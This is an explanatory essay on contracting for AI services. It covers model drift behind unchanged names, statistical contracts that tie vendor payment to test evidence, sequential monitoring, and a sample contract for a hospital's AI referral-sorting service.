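A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five companies whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others in September 2025 and about €13,000 more a year later. The overall pattern of its biases had also changed significantly. Facchini could not determine why, partly because the 2025 records do not include the model version.

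On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor. It announced the switch in a changelog, but the model's responses did not show it. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but only in documentation that it can edit. Facchini found no public contract in which any of the companies guaranteed a stable model.

He recommends that deployers record which model answered each request, and test again after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the model's technical fingerprint. Mukundan and colleagues would add changes on the deployer's side, such as new patients or a new workflow. A contract should name these *revalidation triggers*, because a general duty to report "material" changes lets the developer decide which changes are material.

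A retest should also include measures that are not in the contract. When DeepSeek replaced its model, the gap in the amount given to funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An investor that measured only the amounts would have concluded that the new model was fairer.

### Tying payment to the evidence

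A test with a fixed pass mark can attract sellers of bad products if passing is lucrative enough. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a drug trial that costs $10 million and approves a useless drug 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If companies tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs had an 80% chance of approval, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

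A *statistical contract* prevents this by tying the reward to the evidence. For a simple test with a pass mark, the rule is:

chance that a bad product passes × reward for passing ≤ what the test costs the seller

If a developer pays 20,000 towards a test that passes bad models at most 2.5% of the time, it can't expect to profit from submitting a bad model as long as passing is worth no more than 800,000 to it. If the deployer pays for the whole test, a developer with a bad model has a chance of passing without risking any money on the test.

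The deployer can also offer the developer a choice of tests. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies menus in which each option has its own pass mark, reward and test cost, and the party that knows the product picks one. Suppose a developer pays 10,000 for a test on 400 cases and chooses between two offers. Its average profit, using rewards invented for this example, would be as follows.

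| True failure rate | At most 11 failures, reward 100,000 | At most 6 failures, reward 180,000 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89,900 | 150,300 | Stricter test |
| 2% | 79,000 | 46,000 | Easier test |
| 5% | −8,100 | −10,000 | Neither |

The choice reveals what the developer believes about its model. But Bates and colleagues assume that the seller knows how good its product is, and a developer often doesn't know how its model will perform in a new setting. A menu can therefore discourage a developer that knows its model is poor, but not one that wrongly believes its model is good. Bates and colleagues also note that a cautious seller with a good product may decline the offer.

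Rewards can encourage exaggeration too. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal-Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows that under one standard way of scoring evidence, a seller whose product works at all earns more on average by claiming a larger benefit. He designs payment rules that make the true figure the most profitable claim. These rules are probably too complicated for a hospital's contract, but a deployer can at least avoid paying extra for a bold claim it will not test.

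#### Payment in stages

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to payments made as evidence accumulates. To apply it to the 5% threshold, the parties could keep a running score that starts at 1. They would multiply it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, after each correct answer and by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 after each error. A model that fails at least 5% of the time has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a score of 10, and at most a 1 in 40 chance of reaching 40. These limits hold however often anyone checks the score.

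Suppose the developer pays 10,000 towards the test and receives 50,000 when the score reaches 10 and another 200,000 when it reaches 40. With a bad model, the developer would receive at most 50,000/10 + 200,000/40 = 10,000 on average, so it cannot expect to profit. A model that fails 2% of the time would reach a score of 10 after about 190 cases on average and 40 after about 300.

#### Payment when the customer can leave

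How a developer is paid also affects which model it runs after the sale. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) points out that charging by the amount of text gives a developer a reason to switch secretly to a cheaper model. The paper proposes basing payment on an automated quality score instead.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that a customer's right to leave can undermine simple contracts that pay for success. If the customer pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the developer never gets paid, so it has no reason to use the more expensive model. Paying for each success can also fail. In a coding test the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks at a cost of 27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at a cost of 8.05. A customer who leaves after one success makes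 one payment whichever model is used, but reaching that success costs the developer about 44 on average with Opus 4.1 and 16 with 3.7 Sonnet.

They propose paying a fixed sum on exit if the record up to that point fits the better model more closely than the cheaper one. They assume the buyer has enough bargaining power to set the terms.

### Terms for one purchase

The hospital group and the developer could combine these ideas in the following contract.

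1. **Promise.** The named version of the service will misdirect fewer than 5% of the group's adult referral letters. A wrong clinic or a wrong urgency counts as an error. The service will get fewer than 10% of urgent letters wrong. The promise lasts for 12 months after the service passes its test, unless clause 9 ends it sooner.
2. **Evidence before signature.** The developer provides its test results for this version, with the number, date and source of the letters, how it decided the correct answers, and results for each type of clinic. It lists known weaknesses and what it has not tested. If it has misreported these results, the group can recover all its fees.
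3. **Acceptance test.** The group draws 400 letters at random from the past three months and, separately, 100 letters that needed urgent appointments. The service passes if it gets no more than 10 of the 400 and 4 of the 100 wrong. The developer learns only the totals until the decision is final. Clerks continue to sort all live letters during the test.
4. **Labels.** Two clinicians from outside the project label each letter without seeing the service's answer. A third settles disagreements, and if two clinics are equally suitable, either answer is correct. Each party may challenge up to 20 labels before an outside clinician, who does not know which answer came from the service.
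5. **Cost of testing.** The developer pays 5,000 towards each test, and the group pays the rest.
6. **Payment.** The group pays nothing before the service passes. It then pays 25,000 at once and 6,250 at the end of each of the next 12 months. It withholds the monthly payments after an alarm under clause 7, and releases them if a retest shows that the service still meets the promise.
7. **Live checks.** Each month an auditor secretly selects 60 live letters at random for the clinicians to label. A running score starts at 1, doubles after each error and falls by a nineteenth after each correct answer. An alarm occurs if the score reaches 40.
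8. **Updates.** Every response identifies the version that produced it. The developer gives 90 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its filters, and keeps the old version available during that time. It may make urgent security fixes immediately, but must report them the same day.
9. **Retest.** The promise lapses after an alarm, any update, or a new hospital, clinic or letter format, and the service must pass again on fresh letters. The parties may hold at most five tests in 12 months, including the first. A developer that fails may ask for another test within that limit.
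10. **Fallback.** Clerks take over after an alarm, a failed test or the end of the promise. After an alarm or a failed retest, the group also rechecks letters that the service sorted since its last good result, starting with those it marked routine. For planned updates, the old version may continue until the new one passes.
11. **Losses.** The parties share losses from the service's errors in fixed proportions, and a party that skipped a test required by this contract bears the whole loss. Nothing here limits what a patient can claim.
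12. **Exit.** The group may leave at the end of any month with 30 days' notice, or immediately after two failed tests in a row. The developer then returns the records of past decisions and deletes the letters.

Under these pass marks, a service that misdirects 5% of letters has a total chance of approval below 5% across all five tests. A service that misdirects 2% would pass both parts of a test about 78% of the time, and would pass at least one of two attempts about 95% of the time. Each attempt costs the developer 5,000, and a bad service has less than a 1% chance of winning a contract worth 100,000, so a developer would expect to lose money by submitting a service it knows is bad.

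The alarm is fair to the developer, since a service that performs as promised has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever setting it off. If the error rate rose to 20%, the alarm would take about three weeks on average to go off, but at 10% it would take about three months, by which time the service would have misdirected about 600 letters. Because monitoring can be this slow, the contract also requires a retest after every known change.

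The numbers would differ for another purchase. If the cases that matter are rare, as with missed cancers, the parties could start with a weaker promise and strengthen it as cases accumulate.

### Would these terms work?

If each clinician takes three minutes per letter, the acceptance test takes 50 hours and a year of live checks takes 72. At two minutes per letter, clerks need 800 hours a year to handle 24,000 letters. Together, the test and live checks would therefore use at least 15% of the time saved, and clinicians' time costs more than clerks'. Each retest adds 50 hours, so frequent updates could cancel much of the benefit.

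A poor service costs less to test because the clinicians can stop at the eleventh error in the main sample. If the service gets 20% of letters wrong, they will stop after about 55 letters. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies the general problem of allocating costly evaluation more efficiently. For a tool whose mistakes are harmless and easy to spot, a short free trial makes more sense than these terms.

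A small buyer, such as a clinic with 100 letters a month, would need four months to collect the 400 cases for deVadoss's test. Ten similar clinics could contribute 40 letters each, but a pooled result can hide a failure at one of them. By deVadoss's figures, a service that fails 15% of the time at one clinic and 2% at the other nine would pass the pooled test 33% of the time. The clinics could agree that any of them with four or more errors in its own 40 letters must run a fuller test. This rule would trigger a fuller test 87% of the time at a clinic with a 15% failure rate, and a needless one less than 1% of the time at a clinic with a 2% rate. Liu and Liu also suggest that small organisations share contract templates and purchasing expertise.

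Labelling errors mainly lower the scores of good models. If a service gets 2% of letters wrong and the clinicians mislabel another 2%, the service will appear to get about 4% wrong. It would then pass deVadoss's test about one time in eight instead of nearly nine times in ten. The developer therefore has as much reason as the deployer to want careful labels. Discarding letters on which the clinicians disagree would be a mistake, because those are often the hard ones.

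These terms work because every letter has a limited set of possible answers. An open-ended language model, such as an assistant that staff can ask anything, has no fixed mix of cases and no single definition of failure. Mukundan and colleagues suggest limiting the claim to stated tasks, populations, languages, tools and model versions and, when no representative sample exists, testing the model on plausible scenarios. The contract should then promise results only for those scenarios.

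A contract needs to define failure carefully, even for a narrow writing task. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4, a now outdated model, in which 42% of its summaries of 100 emergency visits contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, though the average potential harm was low. Almost no such tool would pass if every error counted as a failure, but counting only harmful errors would require clinicians to agree on what is harmful. The contract could set a separate limit for each type of error, and might treat changing "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" as serious.

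Large developers' standard terms do not promise any proof that a model generalises, and *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found a similar lack of quality assurances in the generative AI services it studied. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) adds that buyers outside the EU may not get full information because of intellectual property or security concerns, or because their contractual rights are weak.

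The hospital group can still do some of this without the developer's agreement. If the standard terms and privacy law let it send real letters to the service, it can define an error, label 400 letters, check a secret sample each month and go back to using its clerks. But it needs the developer to agree to payment by results, a fixed version of the model and notice of changes.

Of these, the group should insist most on a fixed version and notice of changes, because without them it may not know that its test no longer applies to the model in use. They are also easier for the developer to accept than a promise about accuracy at a hospital it has never seen. Liu and Liu advise organisations that cannot secure essential conditions to document the gap, then restrict the use or decline it. The hospital group could, for instance, let the service suggest a clinic while a clerk reads each letter and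 decides.
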